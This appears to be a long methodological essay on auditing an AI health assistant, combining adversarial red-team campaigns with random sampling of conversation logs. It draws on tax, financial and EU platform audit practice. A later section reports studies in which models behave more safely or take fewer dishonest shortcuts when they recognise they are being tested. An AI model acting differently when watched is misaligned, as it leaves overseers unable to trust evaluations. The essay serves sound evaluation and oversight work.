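The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long kept random and risk-based audits separate. Each year it picks about 15,000 tax returns by stratified random sampling and checks them almost line by line. It also runs narrower audits of returns on which a risk model indicates more tax is likely owed. It uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax individuals underreport. This underreporting is part of the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which one estimate put at $441 billion. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the agency to find out whether one selection of returns could be used both to estimate underreporting and to find unpaid tax.

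Random audits are costly and burden honest taxpayers. In the data Henderson and colleagues used, about half of the random audits each year found less than $200 of extra tax.

The *Adaptive Bin Sampling* method starts with a model that predicts from past audits how much extra tax each return would yield. The tax agency audits a set number of returns with the highest predictions. A formula turns the other predictions into risk scores, and a computer groups returns with similar scores into bins. For each remaining audit, the computer picks a bin with a probability proportional to its average score, then picks a return from that bin at random. If a bin of 2,000 returns has a 30% chance on each of 120 draws, each return in it has a selection probability of 120 × 0.3 / 2,000, or 1.8%, and a weight of about 56. The returns with the highest predictions have a weight of 1 because they are certain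 to be audited.

Henderson and colleagues tested this in a simulation, using the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the population. They used each method to choose 600 returns a year from about 11,000, and repeated the test on 20 different subsets. In the table, bias is the average error in the estimate of underreported tax, and spread is the standard deviation of the error. Both are percentages of the true value.

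| Selection method and source of the estimate | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| 10% random, the rest highest risk; random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| 10% random, the rest highest risk; model's predictions | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
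| Highest risk only; model's predictions | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |

The steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random audits. Its estimate had almost no bias, but the spread was 1.7 times as large, so an auditor who only wanted the estimate would have done better with 600 random audits.

Adaptive Bin Sampling also did better than keeping the risk-selected and random audits separate. Even with 20% of the audits random, the separate arrangement found less tax ($38.7 million) and had a larger spread (29.9%). This comparison is a little unfair to financial auditors' method, because the separate arrangement bases its estimate on the random audits alone, whereas a financial auditor would add in the known misstatements. Both versions of Adaptive Bin Sampling in the table took 80% of their audits from the top of the list, so most of their audits were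 of key items too. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sampling the rest by risk.

An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. The typical error (root mean square) was 26.8% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, but 10.5% for the model's predictions with 10% random audits. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider the model's estimates unacceptable for many public agencies, because nothing guarantees that they are unbiased. Auditors of AI systems should be just as wary, since they would need a good random sample to measure the model's bias.

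### Dividing the reading budget

Once the auditor has sorted the cases into groups, the best number to read from each depends on the group's size and how much its results vary. A rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman makes that number proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. If a share p of a group's cases are failures, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The auditor therefore reads more cases from a group that is large or has a mix of good and bad results, and fewer from one where nearly every result is the same.

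Suppose the classifier gives borderline scores to 20,000 of the health assistant's 995,000 remaining conversations. The auditor guesses that these contain 150 severe failures and that the other 975,000 contain 50. The table shows three ways to divide 6,200 readings between the two groups. For each, it gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of failures if the guess is right and if all 200 failures are instead among the other 975,000 conversations.

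| Rule | Borderline read | Others read | Standard deviation, guess right | Standard deviation, guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 125 | 6,075 | 178 | 179 |
| Equal numbers | 3,100 | 3,100 | 128 | 250 |
| Neyman | 1,229 | 4,971 | 110 | 198 |

Neyman's rule saves the clinicians a great deal of reading if the guess is right, because a sample proportional to size would need about 16,000 conversations to be as precise. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is somewhat worse than under proportional sampling but better than with equal numbers. The auditor can base the guess on a small pilot sample or last year's audit, but the rule always requires a rough idea of the failure rates the audit is supposed to measure.

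Uneven sampling has another drawback if the clinicians find no failures. The upper bound then depends on the least-sampled group, where 4,971 clean conversations are consistent with up to about 587 failures, compared with 481 for an even sample of 6,200. The assistant would miss the limit of 485 for the remainder because of how the auditor divided the reading. An auditor who expects a clean sample should therefore spread the reading evenly. Concentrating on the risky group helps when the auditor expects to find several failures and needs a good estimate of their number.

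### Letting another model estimate the risk

In *active testing*, a computer uses a model's predictions to decide which test cases people should label. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made this cheap enough for large models. They start with a fixed pool of unlabelled questions. A second model, the *surrogate*, sees a few labelled examples and estimates how badly the model under test will do on each question. The computer then draws questions with probabilities proportional to the expected error. For draw number m of M from a pool of N, the weight is

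1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

where q is the chance that the draw had of picking that question. If every remaining question had an equal chance, the weight is 1. A question with half that chance gets a weight of almost 2 when the pool is much larger than the sample. The estimate is the average of the weighted errors.

On four text-classification tasks, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling and the same number of labels. The tests used versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023. For the largest version, a surrogate with a tenth of the parameters worked well. A surrogate as large as the model under test failed on one set of film reviews because many labels were wrong. Of the 45 reviews on which the model appeared to do worst, 75% had the wrong label. The problem disappeared after Berrada and colleagues removed the 136 most suspicious reviews. Similar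 mistakes could affect the health assistant's audit. A clinician who mistakenly reports one failure in a low-risk conversation can add hundreds to the estimate, so a second clinician should check every failure found at a low selection probability.

An auditor runs the test only once and needs to know how far off the result might be. Berrada and colleagues estimate this by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their nominal 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time, but they have no proof that the method works in general. The method would be useless for a sample without failures, because every resample would also have none.

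In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted this kind of weighting to models' free-text answers and found that it did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. The surrogate was often confident about questions that were difficult for the model under test. Those questions had low selection probabilities, so any that entered the sample had large weights and dominated the estimate.

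Liu and colleagues got better results by sorting the questions into five groups and drawing at random within each. The surrogate answers every question ten times, and questions whose answers differ more in meaning go into a higher group. An approximation of Neyman's rule, based on how often the surrogate's answers agree, sets the number of questions drawn from each group. This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision. In one set of tests, sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the squared error by about 9% on average, and the approximate rule reduced it by 16%. Using the true variability, which no auditor would know, reduced it by 17%. These figures are noisy, since at one sample size the approximation beat the theoretical optimum by five percentage points.

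Their rule also keeps the groups' sampling rates fairly close, which limits the damage from a poor surrogate. It adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so apart from rounding it samples no group at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. Those rates would be too close for the health assistant, where Neyman's rule samples borderline conversations at 12 times the rate of the others. Neither team tested failures as rare as the assistant's, so their results don't show how much an auditor could save there.

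### Searching for faults or testing ordinary use

A developer who plans to repair the system may care less about an exact count of its failures than about how many will remain afterwards. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) used mathematical models of conventional software to compare two ways of spending a testing budget. In *operational testing*, inputs arrive as they would in ordinary use, while in *debug testing* the tester looks for inputs likely to cause failures.

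In the simplest model, the program has one weakness, and the developer repairs it if a test finds it. An ordinary test has a probability q of finding the weakness, and a debug test has a probability d. After T tests, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)^T with operational testing and q(1 − d)^T with debug testing. If the budget pays for T_R ordinary tests or T_D debug tests, and both probabilities are small, debug testing is better when

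d × T_D > q × T_R

Suppose the health assistant has a weakness that causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and that the same budget covers either reading 6,200 logged conversations or trying 200 adversarial prompts. The right-hand side is then 0.62, so the adversarial search is the better use of the budget if each prompt has more than a 0.31% chance of exposing the weakness. A competent tester with even a rough idea of where to look could probably achieve that.

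When a system has several weaknesses, the tester may find many that almost never matter in ordinary use and miss the one that does. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". Which method is better can also depend on the number of tests. In one of their examples, a program has one weakness that causes 1 failure in 1,000 uses and 19 others that each cause 1 in 10,000. Debug testing is good at finding the big weakness but almost never finds the small ones. After 400 tests, it leaves an expected failure rate of 0.00226, compared with 0.00250 for operational testing. The two rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.0007, while debug testing still leaves it at 0.0019.

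Frankl and colleagues admit that the example looks contrived, but it suggests searching early and sampling later. They also assume that testers notice every failure and that each repair removes the whole weakness without creating a new one. Retraining a language model can easily break something else, so the health assistant's developer would need a fresh random sample after the repairs. Frankl and colleagues treat all failures as equally serious, though the same comparison could cover severe failures alone.

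### Why adversarial finds can't have weights

The tester who found 40 dosing failures in her campaign wrote her own prompts. To weight those failures, the auditor would need to know how likely she was to write each prompt. Nobody knows that, because it depended on her experience, her guesses and the assistant's earlier answers. Frankl and colleagues write that when testers don't draw their cases from ordinary use, the chance of hitting a weakness bears "no necessary relation" to the failure rate in use. Weights can restore the relation only if the auditor knows each case's probability of selection.

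The tester had neither a fixed list of cases nor a random draw with recorded probabilities. Adapting to what she found was not a problem by itself. The weights in Berrada and colleagues' method remain valid even if the computer updates the risk estimates after every answer, and Zhou and colleagues' adaptive auditor draws cases at random from whichever subgroup it targets. Updating does make the record harder to keep. Henderson and colleagues leave their bin probabilities unchanged during a draw because the overall chance of selecting each return would otherwise be difficult to work out. All three methods draw cases at random from a fixed list and record the probabilities.

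An automated attack program might record the probability of each prompt it generates. But the auditor would still need to know how often real users send that prompt, and for most invented prompts the auditor can't find out.

The auditor can still use her discovery to set selection probabilities for the log. Suppose 3,000 conversations in the remainder match a rule for finding questions about doses late in long conversations. If she gives each a selection probability of 0.2, the clinicians will read about 600 of them, and each failure they find will count as 5. She has to write the rule before the draw. She also has to give every conversation that doesn't match it some chance of selection, because users may run into the same weakness in ways the rule doesn't cover.

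## Drawing one conclusion from the two results

The auditor of the health assistant now has results from the log and the campaigns. In the log, clinicians found 15 severe failures among the 5,000 key conversations and none in a random sample of 6,200 from the remainder, which gives an upper bound of 481 severe failures in the remainder. In the campaigns, 40 of the testers' 200 prompts produced severe failures. Whoever commissioned the audit wants to know whether the assistant passed.

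### The mistake of pooling

The easiest way to get one number is to add up all the tests and failures. That gives 40 failures in 6,400 tests, or 0.625%. Applied to the whole log, that rate would mean 6,250 severe failures, more than 12 times the tolerable count.

The pooled rate depends on how many adversarial prompts and how many ordinary conversations the auditor combined, so it isn't the failure rate of any population. If the clinicians had read another 73,600 conversations without finding a failure, the pooled rate would have fallen to 0.05%, the tolerable rate, with no change in the assistant. If the tester in the fourth campaign had stopped at her first failure, the pooled rate would have been 0.016% (1 in 6,361), and the assistant would have passed easily with the same weakness.

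Pooling the two results from the log is also wrong, even though both come from real conversations. The clinicians found 15 failures in the 11,200 conversations they read, or 0.134%, which would imply about 1,340 in the whole log. But key conversations make up 45% of what they read and only 0.5% of the log. Kept separate, the results are 15 known failures in the key conversations and a projection of zero for the rest.

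### Adding the known failures to the upper bound

The PCAOB's arithmetic for the receivables also works for the log. The health assistant's known and projected failures total 15, and the tolerable number is 500. The remaining 485 has to cover the sampling risk, which the upper bound of 481 measures directly. Adding that bound to the 15 known failures gives 496, so the assistant passes.

With a sample of 3,000, the total would have been 15 + 993 = 1,008. The auditor would have read too little to rule out more than 500 severe failures, but would not have shown that the assistant had that many. The auditor should report that result as insufficient evidence, not as a finding against the developer.

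The confidence in the total is still 95%, because the clinicians read every key conversation, so that part has no sampling risk. If the auditor had sampled both groups and added two 95% bounds, the guaranteed confidence would have dropped to 90%, since either bound could be too low.

Adding the two results gives an estimate of how many severe failures occurred in the logged period. This requires a complete log, a random sample of the remainder, and the same definition of failure in both groups. The classifier doesn't have to be perfect, because any key conversation it misses stays in the remainder and can still be sampled.

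The total of 496 is only 4 below 500, so small departures from these conditions matter. If the clinicians noticed less than about 99% of the severe failures in the sample, the total would exceed 500, and if they noticed 80%, it would be 616. If the 40,000 sessions missing from the log were real conversations and failed as often as the key ones, they would add 120 to the total. An auditor who gets 496 in practice should read more conversations before relying on that figure.

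The sum excludes the 40 failures from the fourth campaign, but the tester's discovery can still affect it. If clinicians treated the 3,000 logged conversations that match her discovery as a new key group and read them all, any severe failures they found would be known failures. Removing these conversations from the remainder would hardly change its upper bound, so five such failures would bring the total to about 501.

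### Setting a separate criterion for each test

An assistant with fewer than 500 severe failures in a year may still have a fault that nobody should accept. The auditor can therefore require the assistant to meet two criteria. The log must contain no more than 500 severe failures, and testers must not find a reproducible case in which the assistant gives a dangerous dose for a child. If a second tester repeats the conversation from the fourth campaign in a fresh session and gets another dangerous dose, the assistant fails the audit, even though its number of severe failures was within the limit.

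Financial auditors make a similar distinction. They consider the nature of a misstatement as well as its size, so a small fraud is still unacceptable when the total misstatement is below the tolerable amount.

The auditor can use one criterion for how often the assistant has failed and another for whether it can fail in a particular way, without converting either result into the units of the other. Requiring the assistant to meet both criteria doesn't raise the risk of passing a bad system. An assistant with too many failures in its log can pass only if the sample misses them, and the chance of that is at most 5%, whatever happens in the campaigns.

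The chance of missing a reproducible weakness is much harder to control. If each campaign had the 35.5% success rate that the AuditBench investigator achieved through ordinary chat, four independent campaigns would all miss the weakness 17% of the time. Bringing this below 5% would take seven campaigns, or eleven at the one-in-four success rate of the health assistant's testers. An auditor who wants the two criteria to be equally strict should plan for enough campaigns before testing starts.

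Testers can arguably break any chatbot if they search for long enough, so the criterion "no failure of any kind" would fail every system. This objection is weaker against a criterion that names the failure, sets the number of prompts and says how often the failure must recur. The auditor should also specify whose behaviour the testers may imitate. A dose that appears only after 30 messages of elaborate role play is a small risk to parents who want a correct answer. The weakness in the fourth campaign is worse, because parents may well ask about a child's medicine at the end of a long conversation about something else.

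The auditor has to write this criterion before the campaigns begin, because after a failure is found, the developer will be tempted to call it unrealistic and an auditor trying to build a reputation to call it decisive.

### Weighting failures by severity

Counting to 500 gives a death and a lasting injury equal weight. A weighted total would give each failure points according to its severity and set a limit on the points.

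Suppose that 3 of the 15 known failures could have caused death and the other 12 lasting injury. An injury counts as 1 point, and the limit is 2,000 points. The sample contained no failures, so it gives no information about how severe any failures in the remainder might be. To get an upper bound, the auditor must assume that all 481 could have caused death.

| Points for a death | Known failures | Upper bound for the remainder | Total | Within 2,000? |
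|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 481 | 496 | Yes |
| 4 | 24 | 1,924 | 1,948 | Yes |
| 5 | 27 | 2,405 | 2,432 | No |
| 10 | 42 | 4,810 | 4,852 | No |

The assistant passes if a death counts as four injuries and fails if it counts as five. Testing the assistant can't settle which weight is right, because that depends on a judgement about how bad different harms are. Nearly all the points also come from failures that nobody has seen. If a death counted for 10 points, the clinicians would have to read about 15,200 conversations without finding a failure, instead of 6,200, to keep the total within the limit.

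Weighting assumes that harms can be added and that someone has the authority to say how. It works better for comparing two versions of a system, or for deciding what to repair first, than for passing or failing one. Suppose an earlier version had 31 known failures, 1 that could have caused death and 30 that could have caused lasting injury. The current version is better if a death counts as fewer than nine injuries and worse if it counts as more, so a developer can compare the two versions without choosing an exact weight. If the criterion uses points, the auditor should fix the weights before testing, report the count at each level of severity, and show whether other reasonable weights would change the result.

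### Multiplying the odds

The last rule expresses each result as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. The auditor starts with the odds between the two hypotheses and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the first result × likelihood ratio of the second result

For the random sample, the auditor might compare an acceptable assistant, with 100 severe failures in the remainder, with an unacceptable one that has 1,000. A sample of 6,200 would contain no severe failures 54% of the time for the acceptable assistant and 0.2% of the time for the unacceptable one. A sample with no severe failures therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant is the acceptable one by about 270.

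That number depends heavily on what the auditor means by "unacceptable". If the unacceptable assistant has 485 failures in the remainder, right at the limit, the multiplier is only 11. The choice of definition can even reverse the verdict that addition gives. If the sample had contained one failure, the sum of the known failures and the upper bound would have risen to 776, and the assistant would not have passed. In the comparison between 100 and 1,000 failures, that sample would still favour the acceptable assistant by about 27 to 1.

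People deciding whether to release a system can use this rule to work out how far the results should change their minds. Kaur shows how to calculate the evidence they need. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release is justified only once the odds that the system is safe are at least 100 to 1. Someone who starts from even odds therefore needs results that multiply those odds by at least 100, so a multiplier of 270 is enough but 11 is not.

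Campaigns are harder to include. Suppose the auditor wants the odds that the assistant has the dosing weakness, and assumes that a campaign has a 90% chance of finding it if it exists and a 1% chance of reporting it if it doesn't. The three empty campaigns favour "no weakness" by 970 to 1, and the successful one favours "weakness" by 90 to 1. Multiplied together, the four results favour "no weakness" by about 11 to 1. That conclusion is clearly wrong, because clinicians have read the dangerous responses and a second tester has reproduced them. If the chance of finding the weakness is 25% instead of 90%, the same results favour "weakness" by about 11 to 1. Once a failure has been properly confirmed, the auditor should treat the weakness as a fact instead of calculating odds on it.

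Multiplication also requires both results to be evidence about the same pair of hypotheses, and here they aren't. The sample concerns how many failures are in last year's log, while the campaigns test whether a particular failure is possible. The results must also be independent given either hypothesis, and they won't be if the same quirk of the system affects both.

Kaur considers whether the weight of each piece of evidence could limit confidence in a whole *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Kaur leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence and doubts that the idea would work with real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments. For the health assistant, the best available method is to add the results from the log, judge the campaigns by their own criterion, and use odds only to help with the decision that follows.

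### Adding confidence levels

Auditors may also be tempted to add confidence percentages together, because some material on financial auditing appears to do so. The large British audit firms generally set a confidence level for each balance according to its risk. In the FRC's review of their methods, the typical requirement ranges from 33–50% for a low-risk balance to 90–95% for a significant risk. Most firms let the audit team count evidence from other work towards the requirement and take a smaller sample.

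The FRC illustrates this with a high-risk balance that requires 90%. Tests of the company's controls contribute 60% and tests of individual items contribute 30%. The diagram joins them with plus signs, although the text doesn't state a total.

If these percentages are chances of detecting a material misstatement, they can't be added, because two procedures at 60% each would give 120%. The FRC doesn't do this calculation, but if the two procedures in its illustration are independent, the first misses a misstatement 40% of the time and the second misses it 70% of the time. Both miss it 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7), so together they detect it 72% of the time, not 90%. To reach 90%, the tests of individual items would need a 75% chance of detecting the misstatement. If the auditor expects to find no errors in the sample, a 75% chance requires almost four times as many items as a 30% chance.

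The FRC gives another definition, under which 95% confidence means a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated. Adding confidence levels doesn't work under this definition either, because the probability depends on what the auditor believed before the test. However, the illustration is generic, some firms don't use numbers for other procedures, and a firm's calculator may combine the numbers properly. The FRC also cautions that confidence levels come from statistics about populations and can't easily be assigned to procedures that have no statistical basis.

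An adversarial campaign is such a procedure. Suppose the auditor of the health assistant counts the campaigns as 60% confidence and requires only the other 35% from the sample. To show with 35% confidence that the remainder has no more than 485 failures, the clinicians would need to read about 880 conversations without finding a failure, instead of about 6,150. If the auditor multiplied the risks instead, the sample would have to provide 87.5% confidence, which takes about 4,270 conversations.

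Even 4,270 is too few, because multiplying the risks assumes that the campaigns could have detected more than 485 failures in last year's log. The testers never looked at that log, so the campaigns should add nothing to the confidence in the count, and the clinicians still have to read all 6,150.

### When the mix of users changes

The total of 496 is for last year. If the auditor uses the same results to estimate next year's total, the estimate depends on how many people ask about key subjects. For example, if a hospital started recommending the assistant to new parents, questions about children's doses would multiply.

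In the table, the total is again 1,000,000 conversations, the failure rate among key conversations is still 0.3% (15 of 5,000), and the upper bound for the others is still 0.0483%.

| Key conversations as a share of use | Failures in key conversations | Upper bound for the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15 | 481 | 496 |
| 0.67% | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| 1% | 30 | 478 | 508 |
| 5% | 150 | 459 | 609 |

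If key subjects grow from 0.5% to 5% of use, the total rises to about 609 and the conclusion reverses, even though the assistant answers each kind of question exactly as well as before. The total reaches the limit long before that, when key subjects pass about 0.67% of use.

These totals are too low for a forecast. The 15 failures are an exact count for last year, but they are only a sample for estimating how often the assistant fails on key subjects, so that estimate has a margin of error. At 95% confidence, the underlying rate could be as high as about 0.46%. With 50,000 key conversations, that would mean 231 failures instead of 150, and a total of 690.

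This calculation is possible because the auditor kept the two groups separate. Nobody could adjust a single overall rate for a new mix of users. The developer can run the classifier every month at little cost and call the auditor back if the share of key conversations approaches 0.67%. The classifier will probably miss new ways of asking about the same subjects, so someone should recheck its recall periodically.

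Users can also change the failure rate within a group. If 500 people used the tester's method for getting dangerous doses, which worked every time once she had found it, the assistant would reach its annual limit from that one weakness. No parent would do this on purpose, but self-harm is also a key subject, and people who want information the assistant withholds have a reason to share prompts that work.

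Last year's log can't show how many people will learn a method that nobody knew at the time. Adjusting for a new mix doesn't help, because the 0.3% no longer applies. The auditor can only state that the count depends on users continuing to ask questions in roughly the same ways, and give the developer the details of the attack without publishing them.

### When the system recognises the test

An AI system may be more careful when it suspects that someone is testing it. If so, campaigns and reruns of logged prompts will both make it look safer than it is, and the two results will seem to confirm each other.

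Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unacceptable assistant recognises tests and behaves perfectly throughout them. At Kaur's illustrative rates of 0.9 and 0.1, three empty campaigns would normally favour the acceptable assistant by 729 to 1. With the 10% chance of recognition, they favour it by only about 7 to 1. More campaigns or reruns could never push this above 10 to 1, because the unacceptable assistant would have at least a 10% chance of passing them all. Kaur makes the general point that if a system adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

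Current systems are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial model families. The study measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

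Li and colleagues also found that every model that judged the conversations considered those generated by Claude models more like real use. This difference remained even when another model had rewritten up to nine of the last messages. An auditor who reruns logged conversations on a new version therefore can't assume that replacing the final responses makes the conversations look natural for that version.

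Evidence is divided on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), published in August, describes the results of earlier experiments as mixed. In some of them, models that reasoned about being tested took fewer covert actions. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, by contrast, found that stated awareness of a test had little effect on benchmark answers in openly available reasoning models. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models refuse more often when they mention being tested, but this is a correlation, and a prompt that looks like a test may also deserve a refusal.

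Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test is not enough to rule out the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely in them without mentioning a test.

The newest results, all from November 2026, also disagree on the direction of the effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents from six OpenAI-studied models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, on long tasks where they met warnings, restrictions or other obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate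 in opposite directions. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about.

A small experiment on an Anthropic model found a large effect in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days and covers one task. The result may also be compatible with the OpenAI result, because the added line told the model it was being tested and also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

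Developers' own reports suggest that the problem is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an analysis in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. A judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of whether those choices were safer or by how much, which an auditor would need to know to correct the results. OpenAI also reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

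An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction, or even assume that tests make a system look safer than it is. The health assistant's log results are the least affected by differences between its behavior in tests and in ordinary use. If the assistant behaves worse in tests, the dangerous doses found in the fourth campaign may be less common in ordinary use than an auditor would infer from that campaign. This is another reason to have clinicians search the log for similar conversations.

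The auditor can also check for the effect by rerunning the 5,000 key conversations on the same version of the assistant. These contained 15 severe failures when real users had them. If the reruns produce only 2, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The assistant may have recognised the test, or the test set-up may differ from the live product in some other way, and either would be a reason to distrust the reruns. A result close to 15 would be reassuring about reruns but would provide little evidence about campaigns, whose prompts look much less like ordinary use.

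### Wording the conclusion

A reader can judge a combined conclusion only if it includes the counts behind it. Kaur looked at nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one measure reported with exact counts of both harmful results and tests. Kaur's template for reporting an unsuccessful search also includes the unit of testing, the upper bound, and the search's success rates against unsafe and acceptable systems.

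The auditor should report the results from the log and the campaigns separately, then state the overall result and the conditions that would change it. For the health assistant, assuming the log covers a single version and has no unexplained gaps, the conclusion might read as follows.

> Version 4 of the assistant did not pass this audit because it met only one of the two criteria. The first criterion allows at most 500 severe failures in the 1,000,000 conversations logged last year. Clinicians read all 5,000 conversations that our written rules marked as high-risk and found 15 severe failures. They also read 6,200 of the other 995,000, chosen at random, and found none. If they noticed every severe failure in the conversations they read, we can say with 95% confidence that the log contains no more than 496. If they noticed only 80% of those in the random sample, the limit would be 616, and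 we could not conclude that the assistant met this criterion. The assistant fails the second criterion if a tester gets it to recommend a dangerous dose for a child and another tester can reproduce the result. Four testers worked separately and wrote 50 prompts each. One found that the assistant recommends dangerous doses when the question comes late in a long conversation about another subject, and a second tester reproduced this. The other three found no failures, but we give their results little weight because they missed this weakness. We do not know how often members of the public will encounter it. Our count of failures applies to last year's use of version 4. It may not hold for future use if the developer changes the model, if high-risk conversations exceed 0.67% of the total, or if users learn how to trigger the weakness. The assistant may have recognised our testers' prompts as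 a test and behaved better or worse than usual, but this would not affect our count, which comes from conversations with real users.

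## How AI audits have used the two kinds of test

Auditors and developers already use both targeted and representative tests, but they rarely publish a rule for combining the results. The closest examples are the audits that EU law requires of the largest online platforms, a proposal for checking whether AI researchers understand their own work, OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT, and ISO 21448, an international standard for automated driving.

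| Case | Population | Targeted part | Sampled part | Form of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform audits (required by law) | A platform's records for each legal duty in the audited period | Extra tests where the auditor has doubts | Representative samples of data | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| Comprehension audits (proposed) | Pieces of research at an AI company | Work chosen for its importance or for warning signs | Work chosen at random | A grade for each piece, with the two groups reported separately |
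| OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT (reported as done) | ChatGPT conversations | Prompts that made earlier models misbehave | A sample of ordinary conversations | Separate failure rates |
| Automated driving (a voluntary standard) | Situations a car may meet | Known hazards | A search for unknown hazards, partly through ordinary driving | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Neither the EU rules, the proposal nor OpenAI's published comparison adds known failures to an upper bound, as the health assistant's auditor did.

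### What EU law requires

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its many duties, such as handling reports of illegal content, explaining how its recommendations work, and assessing risks to elections and public health. Algorithms do much of this work, so the audits often cover AI, though usually not chatbots.

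*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how to conduct these audits, and much of it will be familiar to a financial auditor. For every duty, the auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute, without setting a percentage. A *misstatement* is an error or omission in what the company tells the auditor or in the test environment it provides, so the term covers a false report about a recommendation system but not a harmful recommendation.

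Under Article 9, the auditor must analyse the risks for each duty before testing anything. These are the risks that the company breaks the duty, that its internal controls let a misstatement through, and that the auditor misses one. The auditor can then concentrate on the riskiest duties, which is the closest equivalent in the regulation to selecting key items. But the auditor is selecting legal duties, each of which may cover millions of cases.

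Article 10(5) requires the auditor to at least test the company's internal controls and analyse information about compliance for every duty. Direct tests of compliance, including tests of algorithms, are compulsory only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. Adversarial testing appears only in recital 30, as one example in a list of possible tests. Recitals help people interpret an EU law but don't create duties, so an auditor with no doubts could comply without trying to make the system fail.

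Under Recital 25, which deals with chat functions built on large language models, the auditor should first assess the company's controls and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. This is a reasonable way to save work, but it risks missing rare severe failures, because auditors may not look for them when the controls seem good on paper.

Article 12 covers sampling. The auditor chooses the sample size and method without interference from the company, justifies the choice in the audit report, and aims to minimise the risk of missing a misstatement. The sample must be representative. Where appropriate, the auditor must consider changes to the service during the period, personalisation, and concerns about groups such as minors.

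That is a broader meaning of "representative" than the AICPA's, which requires only unbiased selection. A random sample of 25 posts is unbiased, but if minors wrote 5% of all posts, there is a 28% chance that the sample contains none of theirs. An auditor who needs evidence about minors should sample their posts separately and then weight the results. But Article 12 doesn't mention weights, and it contains no instruction to examine key items in full or to project failures from the sample to the rest.

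The regulation does have a rule for combining conclusions. Under Article 8, the auditor gives each duty one of three:

- *positive*, if the company complied;
- *positive with comments*, if it complied but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't substantially affect the conclusion;
- *negative*, if it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. The health assistant's auditor used the same kind of rule in requiring the assistant to meet two separate criteria. This rule combines conclusions about different duties, but it does not cover how to combine a targeted test and a random sample that concern the same duty. For that, the auditor has a materiality threshold, which may be expressed as a number or in words.

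A rule like this can penalize companies that comply. Suppose there are 75 duties and an auditor has a 1% chance of wrongly giving a negative conclusion on each. If the mistakes are independent, a company that met all 75 would still get a negative opinion 53% of the time. Auditors may avoid this by being reluctant to give negative conclusions, which makes it easier for companies that don't comply to pass.

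Companies also influence the test, because auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that companies themselves use to monitor compliance. Under Recital 16, if a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks on that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". A company with an easy benchmark may therefore still receive a positive conclusion.

### How the first auditors chose their samples

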